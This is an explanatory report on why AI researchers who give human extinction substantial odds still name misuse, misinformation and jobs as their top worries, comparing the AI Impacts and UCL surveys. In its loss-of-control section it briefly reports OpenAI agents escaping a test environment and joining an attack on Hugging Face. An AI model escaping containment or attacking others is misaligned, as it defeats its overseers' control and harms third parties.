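# Why AI experts who give extinction substantial odds name misuse, misinformation, job loss and privacy as their main worries

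## What are the two findings that seem to conflict?

Two surveys of artificial intelligence (AI) researchers produced results that seem to conflict. In December 2024, AI Impacts, a research organisation in Berkeley, California, asked published AI researchers for the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. The median answer was 10 percent, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the survey. In the summer of 2024, a team at University College London (UCL) asked AI researchers what one thing worried them most about AI. Only about 3 percent named existential risk, as O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues report in *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026).

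The two results seem to conflict because one chance in ten is very high for a catastrophe from which humanity would not recover. Regulators ground aircraft over far smaller chances of a crash. A person who believed that figure might be expected to put extinction at the top of their worries, yet the answers the UCL team received most often concerned malicious use, misuse, misinformation and jobs. Still, a researcher who answers 10 percent thinks the catastrophe is unlikely, so these results don't show that AI experts expect extinction.

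The two percentages also measure different things, so they can't be compared directly. The 10 percent is the probability that an individual respondent gives to the catastrophe, while the 3 percent is a share of respondents. A proper comparison uses shares of respondents for both. About half of the researchers in the AI Impacts survey of 2024 gave the catastrophe a chance of 10 percent or more, and about 3 percent of those who answered UCL's question put it first among their worries.

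### A probability, a rating and a worry

In everyday speech, people conflate three things that surveys measure separately. The simplest to define is a probability, which is how likely someone thinks an event is, from 0 to 100 percent. For the extinction question, as worded in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods, respondents enter the probability that further progress in AI will lead to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. People in the field often call such a number a person's p(doom). It doesn't show how often the respondent thinks about the catastrophe or, since the general form of the question sets no time limit, how soon they think it might come.

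In a concern rating, researchers supply a scenario and respondents say how much concern it deserves, from none to extreme. AI Impacts collected such ratings for scenarios over the next thirty years, including faked videos, rising inequality and dangerous groups getting hold of engineered viruses. A rating combines how likely a scenario seems with how bad it would be, and respondents get no instructions on how to weigh the two. They also don't have to rank the scenarios, and can rate every one as extreme.

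*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a Delphi study, a survey in several rounds that lets participants reconsider their answers after seeing the group's. The 272 experts in the study rated 24 risks separately for probability of harm, severity of harm and overall concern. Most surveys are much shorter, and readers have to guess what participants considered when they gave a rating.

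UCL asked an open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", which respondents answered in their own words rather than by choosing from a list. The team then sorted the answers into categories, assigning up to three to each answer. A person's answer will depend partly on how likely and how serious they think each danger is, but also on salience, meaning how readily a danger comes to mind. Salience may have more to do with last week's news or the person's own job than with any estimate of risk. Respondents were also asked only for their top worry. If two researchers both write "fraud", the results don't show that one ranks extinction a close second and the other finds the idea of extinction absurd.

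Someone can consistently consider an event unlikely, think it deserves a lot of concern, and worry most about something else. A homeowner with fire insurance would put the probability of a serious fire in the coming year well under 1 percent. She may well say that fire deserves a lot of concern, because she would lose everything she owns. But she would say the mortgage worries her most, because it comes due every month and she might not be able to pay it in March.

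The comparison is imperfect because her chance of a fire is far below the 10 percent that the median researcher gives to an AI catastrophe. She also has insurance, which lets her stop thinking about a fire, but no policy pays out after human extinction. Her case shows that a person can answer the three questions differently without being confused. It doesn't show whether the same excuse works for a danger that the person thinks has a one in ten chance of happening.

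### Median and mean

Reports on the extinction question quote two different averages, and they lie far apart. Suppose five researchers give these probabilities:

1%, 2%, 5%, 12%, 60%

The median is the middle answer when the answers are sorted from lowest to highest, here 5 percent. The mean is the sum of the answers divided by the number of answers, here 80 divided by 5, or 16 percent. One researcher's very pessimistic answer, 60 percent, pulled the mean above the other four answers. If that researcher had said 95 percent, the mean would have risen to 23 percent and the median would have stayed at 5 percent.

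Real answers to the question have this lopsided shape. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent for the general version of the question in the 2023 AI Impacts survey. For the 2024 survey, the Czech technology site SMARTmania gives a median of 10 percent and a mean of 18 percent in *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. A headline writer could correctly use either the median or the mean, though the mean is more than triple the median in the first survey and nearly double it in the second.

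The median is the better guide to what a typical researcher thinks, but like any single average, it hides the spread. In 2024, about a quarter of the researchers gave 25 percent or more. A median of 10 percent does not mean that one researcher in ten expects extinction, or that researchers agree on 10 percent.

### Who counts as an expert

Both headline results come from surveys of people who have published papers on AI, but the two teams chose their samples differently. AI Impacts wrote to researchers who had published in six leading AI conferences and journals. The UCL team sampled researchers who had posted papers under four AI-related headings on arXiv, an online repository that doesn't require peer review. Its sample therefore included scientists from other disciplines who apply AI methods and social scientists who study the technology, and 77 percent of its respondents worked in universities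 or research organisations. According to Portfolio, staff of the leading AI companies are probably under-represented in the 2024 AI Impacts survey, because those companies now publish less in the conferences and journals it sampled.

Building AI systems and predicting what society will do with them are different skills. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the peer-reviewed account of the AI Impacts surveys of 2022 and 2023, describes the respondents as "experts in AI research, not AI forecasting". Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues treat the answers as one piece of evidence and warn against taking them as a reliable guide to the truth.

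AI safety specialists, who work to prevent advanced AI from doing great harm, are a much smaller group. Several have publicly given high estimates. Evan Hubinger, who works on keeping AI systems in line with human values at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade above 10 percent, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Geoffrey Irving, who has worked for OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at about 50 percent in an interview that SMARTmania describes. The organisation behind that interview series acknowledges that it found speakers through its own contacts and that safety staff are over-represented among them. It is hard to say how much weight such estimates deserve, because these specialists have thought about the question longer than most people, but many of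 them presumably chose the job because they already found the danger large.

Policy practitioners, such as civil servants, regulators and think-tank staff, are a third group, and they probably know more about institutions than about how language models work. Surveys sometimes call all of these people "AI experts", and the choice of whom to ask can change the results a good deal. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026), which compares AI practitioners with the public, found that 33 percent of practitioners took a favourable view of AI's long-term impact. On a comparable question, the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, found 56 percent among the people it called experts.

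### What the words cover

Extinction means that no humans are left. Disempowerment, in the AI Impacts question, means that people survive but permanently lose the power to decide their own future. AI Impacts added disempowerment to capture every scenario that amounts to the end of humanity, including those with survivors. As a result, nobody knows how a respondent's 10 percent divides between the two outcomes. Dangers on this scale are usually called existential risks.

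The UCL categories use some of the same words in different senses. "Existential risk" covers the fear that advanced AI could cause catastrophic or irreversible harm, which is close to what AI Impacts asks about. But "disempowerment" means a loss of human agency or meaning through automation, which could describe one worker's loss of purpose as well as humanity's loss of control to AI. Worries about keeping AI in line with human values and under human control are in a separate category. Anyone adding up "extinction-type" worries from the UCL results has to decide which of these categories to include.

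Loss of control, as the term is used here, is a situation in which people can no longer correct or stop advanced AI systems and cannot later reverse this. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), an experiment that put the AI Impacts question to language models instead of people, lists it as one of four possible causes of extinction or disempowerment. In everyday use, the phrase also covers losses of control that people can reverse. For example, in July 2026 roughly 700 OpenAI agents, AI programs that carry out tasks on their own, broke out of a closed test environment and took part in an attack on the company Hugging Face. Most people would call that losing control of the agents.

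Misuse, meaning harmful use of AI by people, is the vaguest of these terms. The UCL team separated "malicious use", which is intentional, from "misuse", which it defined as incorrect or inappropriate use. Yet one answer it filed under "misuse" describes a powerful tool "in the wrong hands", which suggests intent. Karanam, who sorted most of the answers and describes the work in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, observes that few respondents specified what kind of misuse they had in mind. Someone who wrote "misuse" may have meant students cheating or terrorists designing a virus.

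Near-term harms are those that already occur or that people expect within a few years, such as misinformation, fraud, job loss, bias and loss of privacy. The label describes only their timing. These harms may be large, and they may continue after more advanced systems arrive.

### Two readings

One possible explanation for the conflict is that the survey questions themselves produce the extinction figures. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in the 2023 AI Impacts survey after reading its questions. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he objected that asking about extinction in this way itself promotes the idea that AI threatens humanity's existence. O'Donovan and colleagues add that asking for a probability treats researchers as if they had special knowledge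 of the future and leaves them no room to describe the risk in their own terms. On this view, a researcher who has hardly thought about extinction enters a modest round number because the survey asks for one, and the open question about worries better reflects what the researcher thinks.

This is worth taking seriously because survey answers often depend on how a question is worded or laid out. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasts about advanced AI, lists these framing effects among the known weaknesses of expert surveys. Grace and colleagues found a large one in their own data. In 2023, they asked researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and the forecasts gave a 50 percent chance by 2047. When the question was about every occupation instead, the forecasts didn't reach 50 percent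 until 2116. However, AI Impacts points out that several versions of the extinction question produced medians of 5 or 10 percent that same year, and that many respondents gave figures too high to be a polite way of saying "almost never".

The rival reading is that worry is a poor guide to probability, so both results are sound and need not match. Portfolio takes this view, noting that a person can regard an extreme risk as far from negligible while other problems come first among everyday concerns. Katja Grace, who leads the AI Impacts survey, has also noticed that AI researchers commonly voice more concern about issues other than extinction, though she calls the evidence anecdotal. The same pairing appeared in October 2026 in a survey of 103 researchers by the online publication Cybernews. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that most respondents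 saw the major risks in how people might use AI and in its effects on society. Almost two thirds also found it at least somewhat plausible that a self-improving AI system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. The sample is small, and "somewhat plausible" is not a probability estimate.

This reading also has a difficulty, because the odds are so high. Many people give little thought to dangers they put at one in a million, but it is harder to explain why someone would give little thought to a one-in-ten chance of human extinction.

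The two readings lead to different predictions about the individual researcher. If the wording of the questions produces the high extinction figures, a researcher who names misinformation as the main worry should give a much lower probability of extinction when asked more neutrally, or should disown the higher figure on reflection. If researchers can give extinction substantial odds without it being their main worry, the same researcher should give both answers and stand by them.

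## How likely do AI researchers say extinction is, and what else concerns them in the same survey?

AI Impacts asks a single pool of researchers how likely extinction is and how much concern a list of other dangers deserves, so the answers can be compared without matching samples from two different teams. The survey has had four rounds, with 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022, 2,778 in 2023 and 1,580 in 2024. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, which covers the 2024 round, came out in September 2026, when the answers were more than 18 months old.

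### How AI Impacts finds its respondents

The team invited people who had recently published at NeurIPS or ICML, two large machine-learning conferences, for the 2022 round. In 2023 it added three more conferences (ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) and a journal (JMLR), and it kept the same six venues in 2024. Grace and colleagues found that respondents from the added venues held similar opinions to those from the original two, so the added venues probably don't explain changes between rounds.

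The team looks for an email address for every author and writes to each one individually, which in 2023 meant around 20,000 people. AI Impacts deliberately keeps the invitation vague. In 2023 it gave the topic as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk. Researchers also received an advance announcement, many reminders and, if they took part, about $50. These steps are meant to reach people who have no strong feelings about the subject, because if only worried researchers answered, the whole field would look worried.

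Even so, the response rate was only 15 percent in 2023. In 2024, according to Portfolio, the team sent invitations to 19,874 addresses and got 2,052 replies, or about 10 percent. It then removed people it had invited by mistake, nearly a quarter of those who replied, and analysed the remaining 1,580.

AI Impacts sends most of its survey questions to a random 5 to 50 percent of respondents, and often gives different random groups different versions of the same question. This keeps the survey to about fifteen minutes and lets the team check whether wording changes the answers. In 2023, 95 percent of respondents answered one of three versions of the extinction question. Only about a quarter answered the version that covers the next hundred years, which has led some readers to think that everyone else skipped the subject, when the others had received a different version.

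### Four questions about the worst outcome

Extinction came up twice in the 2023 survey. All respondents received a question about "high-level machine intelligence", which AI Impacts defines as machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents had to assume that such machines will exist and divide 100 percent probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from extremely good to extremely bad. The example for "extremely bad" was human extinction.

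Towards the end of the survey, each respondent also received one version of the extinction question. The general version asks about "future AI advances" causing extinction or disempowerment. The hundred-year version adds the words "within the next 100 years". The loss-of-control version names a cause, "human inability to control future advanced AI systems", and has no time limit. Grace and colleagues report these results for 2023:

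| Question | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely bad long-run outcome of high-level machine intelligence | 2,704 | 5% | 9% |
| Extinction question, general version | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Extinction question, hundred-year version | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| Extinction question, loss-of-control version | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |

Between 41 and 51 percent of respondents gave extinction or disempowerment at least a 10 percent chance, depending on which version of the question they saw. On the question about long-run outcomes, 38 percent gave an "extremely bad" outcome at least a 10 percent chance. The answers varied widely. For the general version of the extinction question, the middle half spanned 19 percentage points, nearly four times the median.

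Adding the hundred-year limit lowered the mean by less than two percentage points. The comparison is rough because different people answered the two versions, but it suggests that most of the probability researchers give to extinction falls within the next century.

The loss-of-control version of the question produced the highest mean and median of the three in 2023, and it also came out above the general version in 2022. This is odd, because losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction, so extinction by that route can't be more likely than extinction from AI by any route. No respondent saw both versions, so nobody contradicted themselves. But a few words about the cause were enough to produce the difference between 5 and 10 percent, so that difference means less than it appears to.

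The figures have been fairly steady over time. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) shows that the median for an "extremely bad" outcome was already 5 percent in 2016. Between the summer of 2022 and October 2023, OpenAI released ChatGPT, and two public letters about the dangers of AI drew wide attention. Researchers' forecasts for high-level machine intelligence moved 13 years closer in that time. But the mean for the general extinction question barely changed, from 15.7 to 16.2 percent, and the mean for an "extremely bad" outcome fell from 14 to 9 percent. If news coverage were driving the answers, both means should have risen sharply in 2023.

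### The rise in 2024

Portfolio reports a median of 10 percent and a mean of 18.3 percent for the general version of the question in the 2024 round. Across all three versions, 1,489 people answered, and their mean was 18.2 percent. Of those respondents, 51 percent put the chance at 10 percent or more, and 26 percent put it at 25 percent or more.

The median on the general version therefore doubled in about a year, but the mean rose by only about two points. People tend to answer this kind of question in round numbers, so the median can jump from one round number to the next when only a few respondents change their minds. Suppose that 48 out of 100 researchers answer 10 percent or more, and that most of the others who think extinction at all plausible answer 5 percent. The median is 5 percent. If three researchers move from 5 to 10 percent, the median becomes 10 percent, though the other 97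 haven't changed their answers. The 2024 results suggest somewhat more pessimism than those of 2023, but much less than the doubled median implies.

Many researchers in the survey also consider the danger very small. In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, the blogger Hanania quotes the quartiles of the 2024 answers as 1, 10 and 25 percent, so about a quarter of the researchers gave 1 percent or less and about a quarter gave 25 percent or more. Hanania concludes that the field can't agree on anything. That goes a little far, since three-quarters of the respondents gave at least 1 percent, which is already a high probability for human extinction.

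Many of those who give extinction substantial odds are optimists on balance. In 2023, 68 percent of respondents thought that high-level machine intelligence was more likely to turn out well than badly, and nearly half of them still gave at least a 5 percent chance to an extremely bad outcome. Almost two-thirds of all respondents gave some probability to both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes. A researcher with these views might think that AI will probably cure diseases and make people richer, but that it has a 5 percent chance of ending in catastrophe.

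### What else they find concerning

In 2023, 1,345 people, about half of the respondents, also rated their concern about eleven scenarios. TIME's *Katja Grace*, a profile of the researcher who leads the survey, quotes from two of them. In one, "authoritarian rulers use AI to control their population", and in the other, AI makes economic inequality worse "by disproportionately benefiting certain individuals". The table shows the share of respondents who considered each scenario worthy of substantial or extreme concern. The figures in the 2024 column come from Portfolio, which paraphrases the scenarios in Hungarian and gives a single range for three of them.

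| Scenario over the next thirty years | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| AI makes it easier to spread false information, such as deepfakes | 86% | 83% |
| AI manipulates public opinion on a large scale | 79% | 77% |
| AI helps dangerous groups make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses | 73% | 69–72% |
| Authoritarian rulers use AI to control their population | 73% | 69–72% |
| AI worsens economic inequality | 71% | 69–72% |
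| A powerful AI has badly set goals | at least a third | 46% |
| AI causes a disaster | at least a third | 43% |

The order is much the same as in the answers to UCL's open question. Misinformation and manipulation come first, and the scenarios closest to extinction come well below them. The extinction probabilities come from the same survey as this ranking, so researchers can't be putting misinformation ahead of an AI catastrophe simply because UCL happened to reach a less worried group.

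But the gap between the dangers is far smaller in the AI Impacts surveys than in the UCL survey, where about 3 percent put existential risk first. In the 2024 AI Impacts survey, 43 percent thought that AI causing a disaster deserved substantial or extreme concern, about half as many as were concerned about false information. In 2023, AI Impacts found that at least a third of respondents had substantial or extreme concern about each of the eleven scenarios. Many researchers apparently take an AI catastrophe seriously without considering it the most serious problem.

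The list also contains no scenario that matches the extinction question. A disaster caused by AI could kill a few thousand people and still leave humanity in charge of its future. And someone concerned about extinction might have expressed that under the scenario about engineered viruses.

The thirty-year limit on the ratings may explain part of why they differ from the probabilities, since the general extinction question has no time limit. It can't easily explain the whole difference, because in the 2024 round researchers' combined forecast gave high-level machine intelligence an even chance of being feasible by 2042, well within thirty years. But when AI Impacts asked instead about the automation of every occupation, the even-chance date was 2098, so what respondents expect from the next thirty years probably depends on which of these futures they have in mind.

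In 2024, 51 percent of respondents gave extinction or disempowerment at least a 10 percent chance, and 43 percent rated an AI-caused disaster a substantial or extreme concern. If the people who answered each question are typical of the whole sample, at least 8 percent of respondents would give those odds yet rate a disaster as less than a substantial concern. The share could be much higher, because the totals don't show how far the two groups overlap.

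### What they think should be done

In 2023, 70 percent of respondents wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority, and in 2024, 72 percent did. AI Impacts defines this research broadly, as work that aims mainly to minimise the risks of AI rather than make it more capable. Its examples include making systems easier to interpret, studying long-term existential risks and developing policies that spread the benefits of AI. Someone who cares only about biased hiring software could therefore support more of it. In 2023, the team added research on bias to the examples that some respondents saw, and this made no measurable difference to the answers.

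A more specific question was about the alignment problem, the difficulty of giving an AI system goals that match what people want. Respondents read a summary of an argument by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who warns that with advanced AI "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". Grace and colleagues found that 54 percent considered this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, and 57 percent thought it harder than other problems in AI. Yet respondents did not generally think it more valuable to work on today than other problems.

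This last answer resembles the puzzle this report examines. Many AI researchers consider possible alignment failure an important and difficult problem, and many give a substantial chance to a disaster that could follow from it, but they don't conclude that their colleagues should drop other work for it now. The survey didn't ask for their reasons, but some may believe the problem will be easier to study once more advanced systems exist, and others may think someone else is better placed to solve it.

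In 2023, AI Impacts also asked 671 respondents how far people's concerns about future risks from AI come from misunderstandings of AI research. About 55 percent chose "almost entirely" or "to a large extent". These answers don't necessarily conflict with the typical respondent's estimate of at least a 5 percent chance of extinction. The question didn't specify which concerns or which people, and a researcher can believe both that a danger is real and that most of the public misunderstands it.

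Respondents also disagree about slowing down. In 2024, when AI Impacts asked which pace of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, 34 percent chose a faster pace, 34 percent a slower one and 29 percent the current one. The share preferring a much slower pace rose from 5 percent in 2023 to 9 percent in 2024. Still, researchers who gave extinction at least a 25 percent chance far outnumbered those who wanted a much slower pace.

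### Does the survey lean towards extinction?

Critics have attacked the survey for its funding, its questions and the people who answer it. Some suspect that AI Impacts might want results that please its funders. Grace replies in the AI Impacts FAQ that money for this kind of work has been easy to find, so she has little reason to please anyone. Much of the money raised for the survey, around $100,000, goes to respondents in order to reduce bias. She argues that it would be strange to spend that much on reducing a bias and then reintroduce it deliberately.

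Her argument doesn't rule out a subtler influence. People who fund research on AI risk will tend to support researchers who already find the subject important, and those researchers will choose what to ask. But AI Impacts publishes all its questions, so critics can judge the wording without guessing at anyone's motives.

Thomas Dietterich complained in Scientific American that the questions take the perspective of existential risk. Grace points out that half of the respondents rated everyday dangers such as misinformation and inequality before the survey mentioned extinction, even as an example. The extinction question comes at the end. This order answers the charge that the whole survey is about extinction, but it doesn't show whether the extinction question is worded neutrally.

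### Who answers, and who doesn't

The most serious criticism concerns the 85 to 90 percent of researchers who didn't reply. In a comment on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), a forum post summarising the results, one reader objected that many AI researchers don't seem very concerned about risk. These researchers may never have opened the survey, and would probably have answered differently.

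Nonresponse could, in principle, distort these results a lot. If only 30 percent of the researchers who did not answer the 2024 invitation would have given extinction a chance of 10 percent or more, the share among everyone invited would be about 32 percent, compared with 51 percent among those who replied, because nonrespondents outnumber respondents by almost nine to one. The median would then fall below 10 percent.

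AI Impacts has several replies of varying strength. One is that its response rate is normal. Grace and colleagues cite an analysis of 199 surveys that found a median response rate of 26 percent, but an expected rate of only about 10 percent for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people. The UCL survey had a response rate of 4 percent. These comparisons show that AI Impacts ran its survey competently, but a survey with a normal response rate can still have a biased sample.

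Researchers who disliked the questions and gave up can't have produced the 2023 survey's median extinction estimate of 5 percent. About 15 percent of those who looked at the questions left without answering any, but they could see at most three pages, and only the third mentioned extinction. Of those who answered at least one question, 95 percent reached the end. AI Impacts also calculated a worst case, in which the people who quit were the least concerned 5 percent and those who skipped the extinction question were the least concerned 5 percent of the remainder. The true median would then be at the 45th percentile of the recorded answers, which is still 5 percent. This calculation covers only people who began the survey, not those who deleted the email.

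Grace concedes that AI safety researchers are probably more likely than others to take part. Some of them know about the survey and are keen on it, and a few have written to check that their colleagues were invited. But they can hardly make up more than about a tenth of the sample. When AI Impacts asked respondents how much they had thought about the social impacts of machines smarter than humans, only 10.3 percent chose the top answer, which describes the topic as a particular interest. Nearly all safety researchers would presumably choose that answer.

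Differences in response rates between demographic groups seem to matter even less. Women took part at about two-thirds of the average rate in 2023 and tended to expect less extreme outcomes, good or bad, but they made up only about a tenth of the researchers invited. People who did their undergraduate degrees in Asia also replied less often than average, and they gave higher probabilities of extinction, so correcting for their lower response rate would raise the survey's extinction estimates.

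The best evidence against the charge of bias comes from respondents who had hardly considered the subject. AI Impacts looked separately at those who said they had given it "very little" or "a little" thought, meaning it had come up in conversation a few times at most. Their median estimate for extinction or disempowerment was 5 percent, the same as for the whole sample. These researchers are unlikely to have taken the survey to warn people about AI, so committed worriers can't be the reason the 2023 median was 5 percent. The worriers may well have raised the mean, since Grace and colleagues also observe that people who had thought more about AI risks seemed to give higher numbers.

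But the same result partly supports critics who doubt that the number means much. If researchers who have never considered the question give the same median as everyone else, at least some of these answers are quick guesses. AI Impacts can reasonably say that it has measured how published AI researchers answer when asked, but it is much harder to know how many of them had a view before they read the question.

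All of these checks concern the 2023 survey. AI Impacts published Grace's replies in October 2025, almost a year before the 2024 results came out. The 2024 survey had a lower response rate and a higher median. The finding about respondents who had given the subject little thought supports the 2023 median of 5 percent, but the 2024 answers would need the same check to support that year's median of 10 percent.

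## What do AI researchers answer when asked openly what worries them most?

AI Impacts wrote the list of scenarios that its respondents rated, so the ratings can't show which dangers researchers would have named on their own. The UCL survey included an open question about the one thing that worried respondents most, and 3,718 of the 4,260 people in the final sample wrote an answer.

### Who answered

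O'Donovan and colleagues collected 43,325 papers posted to arXiv between January 2020 and February 2024 under artificial intelligence, machine learning, computer vision, and computation and language. They randomly selected 99,516 of the papers' 165,226 authors and sent each an invitation to an unpaid survey, followed by two reminders. The survey was open from 20 June to 22 July 2024.

The respondents worked in 92 countries. Of those who named their country, 25 percent worked in the United States, 11 percent in the United Kingdom and 8 percent in China. Another 17 percent of the sample worked in low- and middle-income countries, a group that also includes China. The survey was available only in English. Of the respondents, 71 percent had a doctorate, 81 percent were men, and three-quarters had jobs that mostly involved AI.

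The researchers were also fairly optimistic. Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* reports that 54 percent thought AI had more benefits than risks, 33 percent thought the two were roughly equal, and 9 percent thought the risks were greater. Even so, only 1.4 percent of those who answered the open question wrote that nothing worried them.

The answers are now more than two years old. Tech Brew points out that they predate reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. Researchers might answer differently today, though Playtech describes a small Cybernews poll from October 2026 that had similar results.

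### Sorting 3,718 answers

The team first tried software that groups texts by topic, found it unhelpful, and then sorted the answers by hand. One researcher read a tenth of the answers and drew up 65 categories. After discussing these, the team settled on 51 and sorted the whole set. Karanam, who did most of the sorting, acknowledges that subjective judgement shaped the categories. The paper reports no test of whether a second reader would have sorted the answers the same way.

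The table shows some of the results, with each category's rank among the 50 that the team published.

| Category | Share of answers | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% | 1 |
| Misuse | 9.9% | 2 |
| Misinformation | 8.8% | 3 |
| Impact on jobs | 7.1% | 4 |
| Public understanding of AI | 5.4% | 5 |
| Hype | 5.1% | 7 |
| Bias | 4.5% | 8 |
| Privacy | 4.0% | joint 9 |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% | joint 9 |
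| Existential risk | 3.4% | 16 |

No single worry dominates the answers. Malicious use, the most common, appeared in about one in nine. Few researchers named any particular worry, including existential risk. The malicious use category is only about three times the size of the existential risk category, which contains roughly 126 answers.

Some respondents worried that people overestimate AI. The hype category covers exaggerated claims, and "public understanding" covers non-experts' mistakes, such as believing that current systems are intelligent. Each of these worries was more common than existential risk. One respondent in the malicious use category mentioned rogue AI only to dismiss it: "I am not worried about super intelligent gone-rogue AI itself". At least this respondent, then, had thought of extinction and was more worried about something else.

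The percentages in the full table add up to about 137 because the team could assign an answer to as many as three categories. An answer such as "fake news and unemployment" would count under both misinformation and jobs. Between 18 and 37 percent of the answers must have received more than one category, depending on how many received three. The 3.4 percent is therefore the share of answers that mentioned existential risk, and some of those answers may also have named one or two other worries, even though the question asked for only one.

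### What happens when categories are merged

With so many categories, a worry's rank depends heavily on how finely the team divided it. The team split fears about advanced AI across at least five categories: existential risk (3.4 percent), alignment and control (4.0), advanced AI (2.0), safety (1.6) and disempowerment (1.0). It put the answer "AGI is approaching but we are not ready in terms of safety" under safety. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, a system that can do most intellectual tasks at least as well as people.) It put another, about the "eventual disempowerment of humans" as AI systems become more capable, under disempowerment. Both respondents seem to have much the same worry as people in the existential risk category, but the 3 percent figure that made the headlines doesn't include them.

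The five shares add up to 12.0 percent, which is an upper limit because an answer about both extinction and alignment would be counted twice. The lowest possible figure is 4.0 percent, which would require the answers to overlap almost completely.

The true figure is probably close to the upper limit. When the team counted each answer only once for worries about how people use AI, nearly 25 percent of answers mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use. Those four shares add up to 26.8 percent, so removing the double counting lowered the total by only about two points. If the advanced AI categories overlap to the same degree, about 11 percent of respondents named at least one of them. They might overlap more, because people who fear extinction from AI often do so because of alignment failure.

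Anyone who merges the categories on one side should also merge them on the other. The next table merges the categories for most of the larger worries. All the figures are upper limits.

| Merged group | Categories included | At most |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful or careless use | malicious use, misuse, overuse, uncritical use | 26.8% |
| Hype and misunderstanding | hype, public understanding, expert understanding, anthropomorphisation | 12.6% |
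| False or low-quality information | misinformation, manipulation, slop, telling AI from human content | 12.5% |
| Advanced AI | existential risk, alignment and control, advanced AI, safety, disempowerment | 12.0% |
| Work and skills | jobs, deskilling, creativity | 10.4% |
| Corporate power | power concentration, profit motive, tech companies | 9.2% |
| Unfairness | bias, inequality | 8.3% |
| Privacy and data | privacy, training data | 5.1% |

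Combined, the five advanced AI categories were mentioned about as often as false information and slightly more often than jobs, whereas existential risk on its own ranked sixteenth. But harmful or careless use was still mentioned more than twice as often as advanced AI, and at least 88 percent of respondents mentioned none of the five categories. So the UCL team is right that most researchers' first worry is something else, but the 3 percent figure understates how many of them are worried about advanced AI.

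These categories could reasonably be grouped differently. Manipulation, which means using AI to influence or control people, could go under harmful use instead of false information. The safety category covers unspecified fears about AI being unsafe, so some of its answers may not be about advanced systems. The advanced AI category is also mixed, and its published example is only "I think the most interesting one is AGI." Without these two categories, the advanced AI group would fall to at most 8.4 percent. However, the vaguer "misuse" answers may include some fears of mass killing, and counting them would require rereading the original answers.

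### Do researchers see AI as a normal technology?

O'Donovan and colleagues conclude from these answers that researchers tend to view AI as a "normal technology" rather than a potential superintelligence. They take the phrase from a 2025 essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. On this reading, researchers rarely name extinction because they don't expect AI to become powerful enough to cause it.

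Answers to another question in the same survey make this doubtful, since 51 percent agreed that AGI is inevitable and 24 percent disagreed. The survey gave no definition of AGI and no date, so some of those who agreed may have been thinking of something modest or very distant. Still, half of the sample apparently expects machines that would be far from normal compared with earlier inventions.

Belief in AGI affects what researchers worry about. Among those who consider it inevitable, 5 percent expressed worries about existential risk or alignment, compared with 1 percent of those who don't. Hype worried 2 percent of the first group and 10 percent of the second. Disbelief in powerful AI can't be the main reason so few researchers name extinction, because few of those who consider AGI inevitable name extinction either.

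People who consider AGI inevitable also mentioned privacy more often than others did (5 percent versus 2 percent), so expecting powerful AI evidently doesn't stop people from worrying about ordinary problems.

Women were twice as likely as men to name bias (8 against 4 percent), and researchers in companies named jobs and hype somewhat more often than those in universities. For existential risk, however, Karanam found about the same share in universities as in industry. Most of the sample worked in universities, so without this comparison a reader might suspect that industry researchers, who are closer to the most powerful systems, would have answered differently. The survey doesn't separate the few companies that build the most advanced systems from the rest, so their staff could still be an exception.

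### The argument against asking for probabilities

The UCL team chose an open question partly because it objects to how AI Impacts surveys researchers. In the March 2026 paper, O'Donovan and colleagues argue that requests for predictions "mask the uncertainty and diversity" normal in science. Evidence about the risks of a new technology is always incomplete, and the people who build it disagree about what matters. When a survey asks all of them for the probability of one event, its designers have already chosen which event matters. Respondents can then disagree only about how likely that event is, and a researcher who thinks the real problem is the power of a few companies has nowhere to say so.

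The team also draws on studies in the sociology of technology, which predict that people who work directly on a technology will be less certain about it than people further from the work, who see the results but not the difficulties. The paper sums this up as "distance lends enchantment". If that is right, confident statements about AI from executives and well-known public figures are a poor guide to what the wider field thinks, and a survey should let ordinary researchers express their doubts.

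This argument is partly convincing. Two researchers could both put the chance of extinction at 10 percent, one because she fears that terrorists will use AI to design a virus and the other because he fears that AI systems will escape human control. AI Impacts concedes a similar point in its FAQ, where it notes that some respondents used the survey's comment boxes to mention risks other than extinction.

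But probability questions do reveal disagreement about how large the danger is. Answers to the extinction question range widely, and the UCL question doesn't measure that range. Other closed questions can also reveal mixed feelings. In a survey of 2,352 AI scientists by Bao and colleagues, which the UCL paper cites, 41 percent saw both high risks and high benefits in AI.

The UCL survey also doesn't test the claim that "distance lends enchantment", meaning that people at one remove from the research, such as executives or investors, are more certain than the researchers. It compared researchers with the general public. On one question, about the data that companies use to train AI, 5 percent of researchers and 25 percent of the British public answered "don't know". This doesn't refute the theory, which is about people closer to the technology than the public is, but it is hardly evidence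 that researchers are the less certain group.

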